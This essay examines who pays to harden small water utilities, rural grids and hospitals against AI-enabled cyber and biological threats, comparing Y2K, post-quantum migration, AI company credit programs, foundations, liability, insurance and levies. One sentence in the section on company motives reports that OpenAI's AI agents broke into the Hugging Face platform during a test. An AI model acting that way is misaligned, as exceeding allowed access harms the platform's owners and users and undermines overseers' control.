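Owners also depend on manufacturers to fix flaws in their equipment. After Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, owners of industrial control systems had to wait weeks for the maker to rebuild, test and release the device's built-in software, and if the maker had gone out of business, they never got a fix (Murphy and Stone, *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, 2025). Hospitals have the same problem with scanners and infusion pumps. In a 2023 analysis by the US health department, 96 percent of hospitals said they were running outdated operating systems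 or software with known flaws.

### Organizations that attackers used to ignore

Murphy and Stone think that the debate over whether AI favors attackers or defenders pays too much attention to companies like Google. Most organizations run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations". In a British government survey they cite, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

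Neglect has often been a reasonable gamble, because there were more weak targets than skilled attackers. An attack for profit is worth launching when

p · g > c,

where p is its chance of success, g is the gain and c is the cost. Suppose a criminal has a 10 percent chance of extorting $50,000 from a small utility. The expected gain is $5,000, so nobody attacks if it takes $20,000 of skilled labor. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes very profitable although the utility's security is no worse than before. To make it unprofitable again, the utility would have to lower the chance of success from 10 percent to 1 percent.

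Murphy and Stone expect AI to lower the cost of attacks by doing work that used to need skilled people, and to let people with little training carry them out. They also expect it to remove clues that help investigators identify attackers, such as reused code and the hours they work.

The attacker's gain can be tiny compared with the damage. The WannaCry attack of 2017 caused more than $4 billion in losses, but victims paid about $250,000 in ransom. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack.

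Better tools don't quickly fix an organization that can't use them. Years before the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, auditors found eight deficiencies in how the company patched software and recommended automatic patching and a full inventory of its systems. Equifax hadn't finished the work when a serious flaw became public. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application, and intruders stole records on about 148 million people. AI could probably have found the application, but someone would still have had to connect the AI to Equifax's systems and act on what it found.

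Murphy and Stone consider the objection that these organizations should wait until attackers notice them, since prevention may cost more than a breach. They reply that modernizing takes years, that security workers will be scarce if everyone tries to hire them after a wave of attacks, and that much of the harm from a breach falls on outsiders. Only the last point is a case of underprovision, since the first two are reasons for an organization to act in its own interest.

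The paper doesn't measure how fast attack costs are falling or how fast organizations can catch up, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Many of the signers also sell defenses, but the rise in attacks that autumn suggests they weren't only trying to win customers.

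### Small utilities and hospitals

The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, and more than nine in ten serve 10,000 people or fewer. A system with 1,000 customers who each pay $50 a month takes in $600,000 a year for pipes, chemicals, wages and everything else. Hiring a security specialist at $120,000 a year would use up a fifth of that.

In May 2024, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported that over 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements to assess risks and plan for emergencies. Some used default passwords or let former employees log in. The EPA's inspector general had 1,062 larger systems scanned from the outside in 2024 and found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which served about 27 million people.

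Some of these problems cost almost nothing to fix. In November 2023, hackers linked to Iran took over a controller at a pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They had been attacking internet-exposed devices of that model, often using the default password "1111". Staff switched to manual operation, and customers didn't lose water. A utility can afford to change a password, but it might not have enough staff to get around to it.

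About 900 rural electric cooperatives serve some 42 million Americans. They have around eight customers per mile of power line, about a quarter as many as other utilities, so each customer pays for more equipment. Federal security standards, backed by fines, cover the high-voltage grid but mostly leave out local distribution. The 2021 infrastructure law gave small utilities $250 million over five years for cybersecurity. Split evenly among the cooperatives and roughly 2,000 municipal power companies, that is about $17,000 a year each.

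Rural hospitals are often short of money too. The consultancy Chartis estimated in 2025 that 46 percent of them were operating at a loss.

### Who bears the cost of an outage?

Suppose an attack would leave a town of 5,000 people without water for six days. It would cost the utility $200,000 in repairs and lost sales, and cost residents and businesses another $3 million. Hardening the system costs $60,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of such an attack from 5 percent to 1 percent. The utility avoids an expected loss of 4 percent of $200,000, or $8,000 a year, so it has no financial reason to pay. For the town as a whole, the avoided loss is $128,000 a year, more than twice the cost of hardening.

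This explains well why a private company would spend too little. It is less convincing for a utility that the town or its customers own, because the people who would lose the $3 million also control the budget. They could each pay $12 a year and all be better off. If they don't, the likelier reasons are that they don't know how weak the controls are and that a manager gets little credit for preventing an attack, much as voters gave little credit for flood preparedness.

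More of the harm from a hospital attack falls outside the organization. When ransomware hit the Scripps hospitals in San Diego in May 2021, patients went elsewhere. Christian Dameff and colleagues studied two nearby emergency departments that had not been attacked. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 percent compared with the four weeks before, and the median wait went from 21 to 31 minutes. Scripps had no financial reason to consider these effects on other hospitals when it set its security budget.

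### Washington's retreat

The EPA tried to make water utilities do more about cybersecurity. In March 2023 it told states that existing regulations already required them to check the security of control systems during sanitary surveys, their periodic inspections of water systems. According to MeriTalk, it was the first federal agency to add cybersecurity to existing rules in this way. Three states sued, and two water associations joined them. An appeals court suspended the policy in July, and in October the EPA told state officials that it was withdrawing it (Fox, 2023, *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023*).

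One of those associations was the American Water Works Association (AWWA). According to AWWA, the associations objected that the EPA had skipped the proper legal process, that public notices about the surveys could reveal weaknesses to attackers, and that state agencies lacked the expertise and resources to do the reviews. The last objection is serious, because an inspector who can't recognize an unsafe controller won't help, and utilities would still need money to replace the ones a good inspector finds. AWWA (2023) still asked for strong security measures, and it has long favored an industry-led standards body like the one for electricity, but no such body has replaced the withdrawn rule. The EPA instead encouraged states to review utilities voluntarily and offered risk assessments, expert advice and training.

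The State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program provided $1 billion over fiscal years 2022 to 2025. The United States has about 90,000 local governments, so an even split would have given each about $2,800 a year. Annual funding fell from $400 million in 2023 to $100 million in 2025, while the share that states had to contribute rose from 20 to 40 percent. The program's legal authority expired in September 2025, and Congress revived it only temporarily.

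At the same time, the federal government stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which warns state and local governments about attacks. The center now charges for membership. Warning an extra member costs almost nothing, so the fee turned something close to a public good into a club good. Small towns with tight budgets are the most likely to drop out, and once they leave, the center may also stop hearing about attacks on them.

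The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps infrastructure operators protect themselves, lost about a third of its roughly 3,300 staff in 2025. It was still recovering when it published a four-year strategy in October 2026, according to Geller's *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan* (2026). A law that encourages companies to share information about attacks also has an uncertain future. Operators want Congress to renew it for ten years, according to Geller's *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026).

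These cuts are hard to reconcile with the government's own strategy. In June, CISA's acting chief called major disruptions of critical infrastructure inevitable, and Geller's *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (2026) describes a federal shift from preventing attacks to withstanding them, which depends even more on local equipment and staff.

Electricity has fared better. President Trump declared the security of the high-voltage grid a national emergency in August (Regan, *Powering the Future*, 2026), and the Energy Department is using AI to find the grid's weaknesses (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026). AI companies have also started to offer help, for example through OpenAI's Daybreak and Grid Protectors programs.

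### Europe's approach

The European Union relies more on legal duties. Its NIS2 directive covers 18 sectors, including energy, health and drinking water. Operators must manage their security risks, plan for outages and check their suppliers. They must warn authorities within 24 hours of learning about a serious incident and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The most important operators face fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, and countries can hold managers personally responsible. In effect, the fines make operators pay for part of the harm their security failures cause others.

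Member states were supposed to write the directive into national law by October 2024, but in May 2025 the European Commission warned 19 of the 27 that they still hadn't fully done so.

NIS2 would not solve the American problem of small operators either, because it mostly exempts organizations with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in revenue. That would leave out most small US water utilities. Requiring organizations to improve their security also doesn't give them the money to do it. In a 2024 survey by the EU's cybersecurity agency, 34 percent of small and medium-sized organizations said they couldn't ask for the extra money they would need to comply.

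### The Year 2000 repair

Governments and companies have completed at least one huge upgrade of old computer systems on time. Programmers had long saved memory by storing only the last two digits of the year. After December 31, 1999, a computer might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate interest, reject a valid credit card or shut down.

The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on repairs, about $360 per person. Few serious failures followed. The Pentagon temporarily lost information from some spy satellites, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, England, sent more than 150 pregnant women wrong results from Down syndrome tests.

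Because the date was fixed, organizations couldn't put off the work for another budget year. The losses would also have been largely private, since a bank that couldn't calculate interest or a manufacturer that couldn't send invoices would have hurt itself first. Large companies asked their suppliers to show they were ready, which put pressure on smaller companies as well.

Disclosure rules let outsiders see which companies were behind on fixing the Year 2000 computer problem. In 1998 the Securities and Exchange Commission told public companies to report their readiness, costs and plans in case repairs failed. Bank regulators set deadlines for testing and sent examiners to check. A law passed that year also gave companies some protection from lawsuits over honest statements about their readiness, so they had less reason to withhold useful test results.

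The United States probably wasted some of the $100 billion. Skeptics say it may have wasted much of it, because Italy and Russia spent far less and had few failures. But those countries' experience doesn't show that everyone could have waited. Late starters could install software that manufacturers had already repaired for earlier customers, so they were partly free riding, and some of them depended less on computers.

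Fixing the Y2K bug was also easier than hardening a utility against attackers, because nobody was trying to exploit flaws in the repairs and a corrected date bug didn't need fixing again. Even then, the pressure was weaker on small public utilities. In 1999, congressional auditors said they had too little information to judge whether the water industry was ready.

### The switch to quantum-resistant cryptography

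Computers use public-key cryptography to agree on secret keys and to check each other's identity. The most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, rely on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. Post-quantum cryptography relies on different problems. The old systems are embedded in a vast number of products, so replacing them resembles the Year 2000 repair, except that nobody knows when a large enough quantum computer will exist.

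AI has given organizations another reason to switch to post-quantum cryptography quickly. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public and are withholding their methods. But they brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and plan to finish critical systems sooner.

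Three days earlier, the National Security Agency (NSA), which the companies had helped to warn, had urged owners and suppliers of US national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the transition. In its advisory, the NSA said that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later (quoted in Tsai 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The instructions were to list where the old algorithms are in use, update the systems that issue digital identities, and decide what to do with equipment that can't be patched (summarized in Otto 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*).

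From January 1, 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms, and an executive order brought the whole federal government's deadline forward from 2035 to 2030. Neither sets a date for a town's water utility. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which seven other large technology companies signed, calls for everyone to switch "as soon as possible" but gives no date either.

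Small operators will get part of the upgrade without doing much. Browsers, phones and cloud services switch to post-quantum cryptography when their makers update them, and by late 2025 more than half of the human web traffic that Cloudflare handled already used post-quantum key exchange. Equipment with the old cryptography built in, such as radios, remote-access boxes and controllers, is harder to upgrade. If an attacker could forge a manufacturer's digital signature, a controller might accept a malicious update as genuine. Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, a security company that sells products for this transition, told Otto that the challenge would be greatest for critical infrastructure and other organizations short of money and staff.

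The private incentive is also weaker than in 1999. If someone stores a hospital's encrypted records today and reads them in 2030, most of the harm falls on the patients. Banks have more of their own money at stake, and they are also getting federal help through a Treasury program that Geller's *Treasury to help financial firms transition to quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) describes.

An operator may have to switch twice. Around the same time, Anthropic published separate research that slightly weakens the mathematical basis of two of the new standards. Anthropic found no practical way to break them, but said it was "somewhat less confident" in them over the long run. It therefore makes sense to pay extra for equipment whose cryptography the owner can replace.

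### When hardening gets paid for

| | Year 2000 repair | Cryptography switch | Other utility hardening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | January 1, 2000, for everyone | 2030 for US federal agencies; unknown for attacks | Usually none |
| Who loses first | Mostly the owner | Often people whose data leak | The operator, its customers and its neighbors |
| Who checks | Investors, customers, bank examiners | Federal buyers, for their own systems | Regulators for the high-voltage grid; few for US water |

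Lack of proof is a minor problem here, because nobody doubts that an offline backup or a new password helps. It's harder to say how much a whole package of measures lowers the risk. The comparison suggests that owners pay when missing a known date would hurt them and somebody outside can see whether they are ready. In 1999, only the date was a matter of luck. Governments can set dates, as they have for federal cryptography, and they can require operators to report on their defenses confidentially to an inspector, which avoids publishing details that attackers could use.

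Purchasing rules are useful because manufacturers often sell the same models to everyone. Once federal buyers demand replaceable cryptography, a small utility can buy it without persuading the manufacturer to add it. But a utility that replaces its controllers every 20 years replaces only 5 percent of them a year, so if it bought only compliant models from January 2027, 80 percent of its controllers would still be old at the end of 2030. It could go faster only if somebody paid to replace equipment that still worked, and many small utilities couldn't afford to.

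Hardening is cheapest when an operator is already rebuilding. Pendleton and colleagues write that utilities began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with the security consequences since. They see the same thing happening with AI and want safeguards in place before changing course becomes too expensive. They also think the AI investment boom provides a strong enough foundation and incentive to support these measures. A utility buying an AI control system could, for instance, require the seller to include a manual fallback and train staff to use it.

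The power grid has the best chance of being hardened. Krejsa, in *Securing the Race for AI, Powering the Race for the Future*, observes that electricity demand from data centers is paying for a modernization that no other critical infrastructure sector is getting. Data center owners also lose money when the power fails, so they have a reason to want a secure supply. But the new money goes where data centers need power, and a small town's water plant may get none of it, even if there is a data center nearby.

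## Who else could pay

Data center owners help pay for a stronger power grid because they need the electricity. In a March 2026 pledge arranged by the US government, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI agreed to build, bring or buy the generation their data centers need and to pay for the equipment that delivers the power (The White House, *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge*, 2026).

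The promise is somewhat enforceable because a data center can't run without a connection, and utilities and regulators decide who gets one. Nobody has similar leverage over a company that benefits from a sewage sampler. If taxes don't pay for such defenses, somebody else needs a reason to pay, or a law has to make them.

### What AI companies have offered

The largest offer is OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), a $1 billion program announced on September 3. It gives organizations with small security budgets subsidized use of OpenAI's security models, along with training and technical help. The program prioritizes water systems, grid operators, local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wants participants to use the full $1 billion within six months.

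Very little of OpenAI's $1 billion for Daybreak is cash. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* describes it as credit for OpenAI's own products. If a dollar of credit costs OpenAI 40 cents in computing, the full billion would cost it $400 million, or more if paying customers wanted the same chips. The billion is also a target, not the amount spent so far. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access.

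Anthropic's offer for Project Glasswing, its search for software flaws, had a similar mix. In April 2026 the company promised up to $100 million in model credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organizations. Less than 4 percent of the total was cash, but volunteer maintainers need cash to take time off from their other jobs.

The biggest joint effort in biology is Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced it on October 24 with "up to £300mn" in support. The government is contributing £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) notes in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of the companies' share is cash, so taxpayers will presumably pay for most of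 the salaries and laboratory work. The lab will start by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. The government's contribution alone is 33 times the £3 million that Britain recently gave its sewage-sequencing program.

OpenAI is contributing through an existing program that offers vetted researchers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, which describes the program, does not specify a sum of money. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is using GPT-Rosalind to help design medical countermeasures. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccines, also has access.

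OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* describes a plan to reduce electricity use at the company's future computing campuses when the grid is under strain. That could help a utility through a shortage after an attack, as it would in a heat wave, but it doesn't defend the grid against attackers by, for example, securing substations.

| Commitment | Cash | Credits, access and services |
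|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation security grants, several companies | $12.5 million | – |
| Project Glasswing, Anthropic | $4 million | Up to $100 million |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, OpenAI | No separate sum announced | $1 billion, including training and support |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million, all from the government | Up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Rosalind Biodefense, OpenAI | None announced | Free model use, no total given |

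The companies' other cash grants are small. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports that the fund, which AI companies and philanthropists support, gave a little over $5 million to 11 projects, some of them in biosecurity and cybersecurity. *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that OpenAI divided $1 million among 14 policy projects. OpenAI has also invested in biodefense startups. The Miami Herald mentions $30 million for Valthos, which included money from other investors, and $15 million for Red Queen Bio. But startups eventually need customers, so investment helps least with defenses that nobody wants to buy.

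### What a company gets out of it

A company can gain from protecting people who aren't its customers. Doing so may repair its reputation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) notes that OpenAI had been under more scrutiny since July, when its AI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during a test. Protecting non-customers may also reduce a company's risk of lawsuits, or give governments less reason to restrict its models.

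The free program may also win OpenAI customers, because a utility that gets used to the tools may start paying when the credits run out. *Sam Altman pitches utilities on AI grid defense* (Mak, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive met power company executives in September and suggested OpenAI's own security services as one solution. OpenAI announced that month that government defenders outside the free program get half off the standard price for the basic Daybreak tier and pay full price for the advanced one.

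A utility may also be unable to pay for defenses, because regulators limit which costs it can pass on to its customers. OpenAI's head of energy policy, John McCarrick, told Mak that utilities, unlike big banks, "cannot decide to spend a lot of money on technology".

These motives favor software. A company that already runs the models can supply credits at a cost below their list price, put its name on them and perhaps turn the recipients into customers. If it gave a school $500 for an ultraviolet lamp, it would spend the full $500 and gain no customer. The same is true of a pump or an electrician's wages. The companies also face a free-rider problem. If OpenAI paid for a pump to harden a water plant, its rivals would share the benefit, because the plant would be safer from attacks that use any company's model. OpenAI would keep more of the benefit from branded credits.

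Software credits can still be very useful. After attacks on several US water systems, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits and help. OpenAI says the states' and utilities' teams reviewed code and settings, developed patches and confirmed the fixes while the plants kept running. By September about 2,000 organizations and workspaces were using Daybreak, including security companies, defense organizations and law enforcement. These probably have more expert staff than a small water utility.

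If OpenAI divided the $1 billion in credits equally among the country's 50,000 community water systems, each would get $20,000. But Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reports that operators of critical services have long lacked staff and time as well as money. A utility whose only technician is repairing a water main won't use its credits on code review, and a model can't replace an unsupported controller. To help with staffing, OpenAI has a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center that trains an initial group of public and water-system defenders, but it doesn't replace the center's lost federal funding.

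AI companies propose that others pay for some of the defenses. In an August letter hosted by OpenAI, they asked governments to pay for cyber defense, beginning with essential services that are short of staff or money. Two months later, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for laws requiring AI developers, the companies that host or deploy models, and users to secure the systems they control. Such laws would raise costs for OpenAI's competitors as well as for OpenAI.

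### Foundations

A foundation doesn't need customers, so it can pay for lamps and sewage samplers. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised a combined $25 billion for AI resilience and curing disease. It hasn't said how it will divide the money, and it has given no schedule beyond "the years ahead".

Spending has started on a smaller scale. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, Taylor expected the foundation to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programs, including jobs and community work. In mid-2026, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in resilience grants, about half a percent of the $25 billion. The grants cover pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people, so only part of the money goes to the defenses in the optimistic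 scenarios.

Grants on the disease side have been at least as large. In September, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced in *Public Data for Health* more than $125 million for shared scientific data, on top of the $100 million that the foundation had announced in April for life sciences. They argue that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive to fund them. This public-goods argument also applies to early warning of pandemics. One cancer center received $40 million, according to ABC7's *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026), while SecureBio received $17.2 million for its pathogen-sequencing network.

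SecureBio plans to use its grant to cut the time between taking a sample and getting a usable result from fourteen days to three. If infections double every four days, an outbreak would be almost seven times smaller when the result arrived. SecureBio will also extend its nasal-swab program to three more cities and raise its output to 80 billion read pairs a week.

The grant is unusually clear evidence that a lack of money was the obstacle. SecureBio's laboratory could already process more than 80 samples a week, but it had been processing far fewer because sequencing supplies were too expensive.

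But 80 billion read pairs a week is only about enough to catch a Covid-like virus in two sewersheds by the time 0.01 percent of people have had it. That estimate uses the favorable figures from Northern California. SecureBio acknowledges that a system able to protect a whole country would cost far more. It hopes to show governments and other donors what they would get for their money.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has supported this work before. It lists two grants to SecureBio, of $3.43 million and $4 million, and one of $754,525 to the University of Pretoria for a study of far-UVC. A trial large enough to detect a 9 percent reduction in infections might cost around $55 million, or 73 times the Pretoria grant. That would be a large expense for most foundations, but not for one with $25 billion to give away.

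Paying for that trial would be a very good use of a donor's money, because one convincing result is enough for everybody. So would spending the roughly $10 million that might clear the open-source repair backlog, since one good patch is also enough for everybody. With best-shot goods like these, a few large donors can overcome free riding by paying the whole bill.

Weakest-link goods are much harder for donors to pay for. If hardening a water system costs $60,000 a year, hardening all 50,000 in the United States costs $3 billion a year. The OpenAI Foundation could fund this for about eight years if it spent nothing on disease or anything else. It would also have to find the weakest systems, and the utility that most needs a grant may have nobody free to apply for one.

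A foundation can pay to protect the least protected place, but it also needs access to that place. Donors have come close to eradicating polio, which can spread again from any country that still has it. Since 1988, governments, Rotary and the Gates Foundation have spent roughly $20 billion and cut cases by more than 99 percent. Yet the virus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025, partly because vaccinators couldn't safely reach some children.

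Depending on one donor whose wealth comes from AI is risky. The OpenAI Foundation's main asset is a stake of about a quarter in OpenAI, so a disaster that lowered the company's value would leave the foundation with less to give when people needed more help. SecureBio also assesses the biological risks of OpenAI's models. It keeps separate leaders and budgets for that work, and the grant can't pay for it. Even so, a government that relied on SecureBio's warnings about AI would have reason to want SecureBio to have other sources of income.

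### Making the manufacturer pay

A law can require people to pay for defenses they would never fund voluntarily. Building codes do this for clean air, though they mostly apply to new and renovated buildings. For software, the most ambitious law is the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly every product with software in it, from baby monitors to industrial controllers.

As adopted in 2024, the law applies in stages. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. From December 11, 2027, they must design new products securely and supply free security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

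The law addresses free riding on open-source code by requiring a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a free component to report it to the maintainer and share any repair it writes. A company that repairs a library for its own product therefore also repairs it for its competitors. Volunteers who give their code away are largely exempt, which is sensible because a fine would probably make them stop. However, the law doesn't require anyone to pay the volunteer who checks the manufacturer's repair.

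These rules mostly don't cover old equipment. A controller sold in 2020 doesn't have to meet the design and update requirements unless somebody substantially modifies it, and the utility that owns it may keep it until 2040. The law also can't make customers install updates. But manufacturers tend to sell the same product everywhere, so American utilities will probably get some of the benefit without paying for it.

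### Liability, and its limit

Lawmakers can also let victims sue, and leave companies to decide how to avoid the damage. An EU directive that member states were supposed to put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. Software makers can therefore be liable for injuries and property damage from defects, even if they weren't negligent. The directive covers only harm to individuals, so a hospital couldn't use it to recover the cost of canceled operations.

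Liability could give an AI developer a reason to pay for other people's defenses. If it expected to owe $20 million after an attack on a water utility, it might spend $1 million to prevent the attack. But the victim would have to show which model the attacker had used, and perhaps that better safeguards would have stopped him. That is difficult if he used a modified copy of an open-weight model on his own computer.

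Even when proof is easy, a company can't fully pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and faces a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $5 trillion pandemic. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its expected liability is $50 million a year. A safeguard that costs $500 million a year and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm by $2.5 billion a year but the developer's expected liability by only $25 million. A developer that looked only at its own losses wouldn't buy it. A town that gets 1 percent of the benefit of a shared warning network has the same incentive problem.

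The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed a way around this limit. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would pay while it still had assets. The proposal depends on near misses happening and on juries being able to estimate the probability of something that has never happened. It works best for accidents with warning signs, and less well for a pathogen that someone builds and releases on the first attempt.

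### What fire insurers did

Insurers have a strong record of getting people to pay for safety. In 1835 Zachariah Allen, who owned a textile mill in Rhode Island, asked his insurer for a lower premium because he had improved the mill's protection against fire. The insurer refused, so he and other mill owners started a mutual insurance company that inspected its members' mills and turned away the dangerous ones. In the 1890s, insurers in Chicago helped fund the workshop that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. Zaremba cites this laboratory as a model for what AI needs.

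A testing laboratory partly solves the free-rider problem that keeps far-UVC makers from funding a large trial. Only a company that paid for a test can put the laboratory's mark on its product, so companies have a reason to pay. The mark can show that a lamp emits the right wavelength and little ozone, but not that it prevents illness, so somebody still needs to fund the trial.

Insurers could do something similar with cyber defenses. Many already require customers to have offline backups and a second login step before selling them a policy. They have less reason to pay for clean air. If a health insurer covers 5 percent of a city and pays for lamps that disinfect the air in the train station, about 95 percent of the savings go to other insurers and their customers. A national health service would keep nearly all of the savings.

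Fires also usually burn one building or district at a time, so the premiums from everyone else can cover the loss. A pandemic or a widespread cyberattack hits most customers at once. Many insurers exclude pandemics from business policies, and since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed cyberattacks from standalone cyber policies. Insurers have no financial reason to pay for preventing losses they exclude.

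AI developers could pool their liability, as American nuclear power companies do. Each nuclear company buys about $500 million of insurance per plant site, and if an accident costs more than that, all of them must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor. The pool comes to about $16 billion, and it gives each company a reason to care whether the others are careful. AI developers in a similar pool might find it worthwhile to harden a water system together, but $16 billion would cover well under 1 percent of the cost of a $5 trillion pandemic.

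### Promising to buy

Manufacturers may hesitate to develop a defense or build a factory for it because they doubt that buyers will appear. In an advance market commitment, donors promise to pay a set price for a product that meets a standard, and they pay nothing if no one makes it.

The best-known commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a major cause of pneumonia in young children. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion so that manufacturers would receive $7 for each of their first doses in poor countries, instead of at most $3.50. In return, manufacturers promised to supply large quantities at the lower price for ten years. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported in 2020 that more than 150 million children had received the vaccine, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. Poor countries caught up with the worldwide vaccination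 rate about five years faster than they did for the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment.

The subsidy works out to about $2,100 per life saved, excluding the base price of the doses, and some of the children would have been vaccinated anyway. Two of the vaccines were close to approval when donors signed the agreement, so the result is better evidence that a commitment can get factories built than that it can produce an invention. Doctors Without Borders complained that the donors were overpaying two large drug companies for a vaccine that was already profitable in rich countries.

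A commitment for far-UVC could address both the lack of a trial and the lack of factories. Donors might promise $100 toward each of the first five million lamps ($500 million in total) if a large trial first finds that the lamps reduce illness. Only makers that had helped pay for the trial would qualify for the subsidy on the first million lamps. They would share $100 million for funding a $55 million trial, which is attractive if they think success is likely. If the trial failed, the donors would owe nothing and building owners would avoid a bad purchase.

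Such a contract is harder to write for pathogen sequencing, because the buyer needs a service that works every week for decades. Purchase commitments also don't solve free riding among the funders, because every country would prefer that others put up the $500 million.

### A contract that makes free riding pointless

The economist Alexander Tabarrok described a contract for that problem in 1998. In an ordinary assurance contract, as in crowdfunding, people pledge money and pay only if the total reaches a threshold. In his dominant assurance contract, people who pledge also get a small bonus if the threshold isn't reached.

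Suppose three towns could share a sampling station that costs $90,000 and is worth $50,000 to each of them. An organizer asks each town to pledge $35,000. If all three sign, the organizer builds the station. If any refuses, no town pays, and the organizer gives $2,000 to each town that signed.

| | The other two towns sign | At least one other town refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This town signs | Gains $15,000 | Gains $2,000 |
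| This town refuses | Gains nothing | Gains nothing |

Each town does better by signing whatever the others do, so all three sign. The organizer collects $105,000, spends $90,000, keeps $15,000 and pays no bonus. Without the offer of a bonus, a town that expected the others to refuse would have no reason to sign, and the station might never get built.

The contract works so well here because the project needs every town. If all of a hundred towns had to sign, one stubborn mayor could stop the project. The organizer could lower the threshold to 80, but then each town would want to be among the 20 that benefit without paying. Exactly 80 signing would be a stable outcome, but the contract doesn't determine which 80, and the project fails if too many towns refuse because they expect others to sign. The organizer also needs to know roughly how much each town values the station. At a price of $55,000,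 all three towns would refuse, or sign in the hope of collecting the bonus.

Laboratory experiments by the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas suggest that refund bonuses help groups reach their targets, but organizers have rarely tried them with large projects. The bonuses seem best suited to a few neighboring utilities that want to share a security specialist, or to the tenants of one office building. They are a poor way to fund a national sequencing network, because the government can tax everyone instead.

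### A levy on AI

A government could tax AI companies and reserve the money for defenses. If the industry's yearly revenue were $200 billion, a 1 percent levy would raise $2 billion, which, unlike credits, could pay for pumps and wages. In the first year, that would cover genomic surveillance at the peak US spending level of $360 million a year, a $55 million trial of far-UVC and a $100 million translation of critical open-source code into a safer language, leaving almost $1.5 billion for utilities.

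A levy also stops AI companies from free riding on each other, because they all pay the same rate. It would miss a foreign developer that gives its model away, even though criminals may prefer that model. A levy on computing would catch a company that trains a free model in a domestic data center, but not one that trains it abroad. These gaps would be serious in a levy meant to discourage dangerous models, but they matter less in one meant to raise money, because a germicidal lamp works just as well against a pathogen designed with an untaxed model.

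The oil industry already pays a tax of this kind. Since 1990, a charge of a few cents a barrel has supported a US fund for cleaning up oil spills, although Congress has let the charge lapse more than once. Nuclear waste is a less encouraging precedent. From 1983 to 2014, the customers of nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour toward a permanent disposal site. The levy eliminated free riding, and the fund grew to more than $40 billion, but the country still has no site because the government couldn't agree on where to put the waste.

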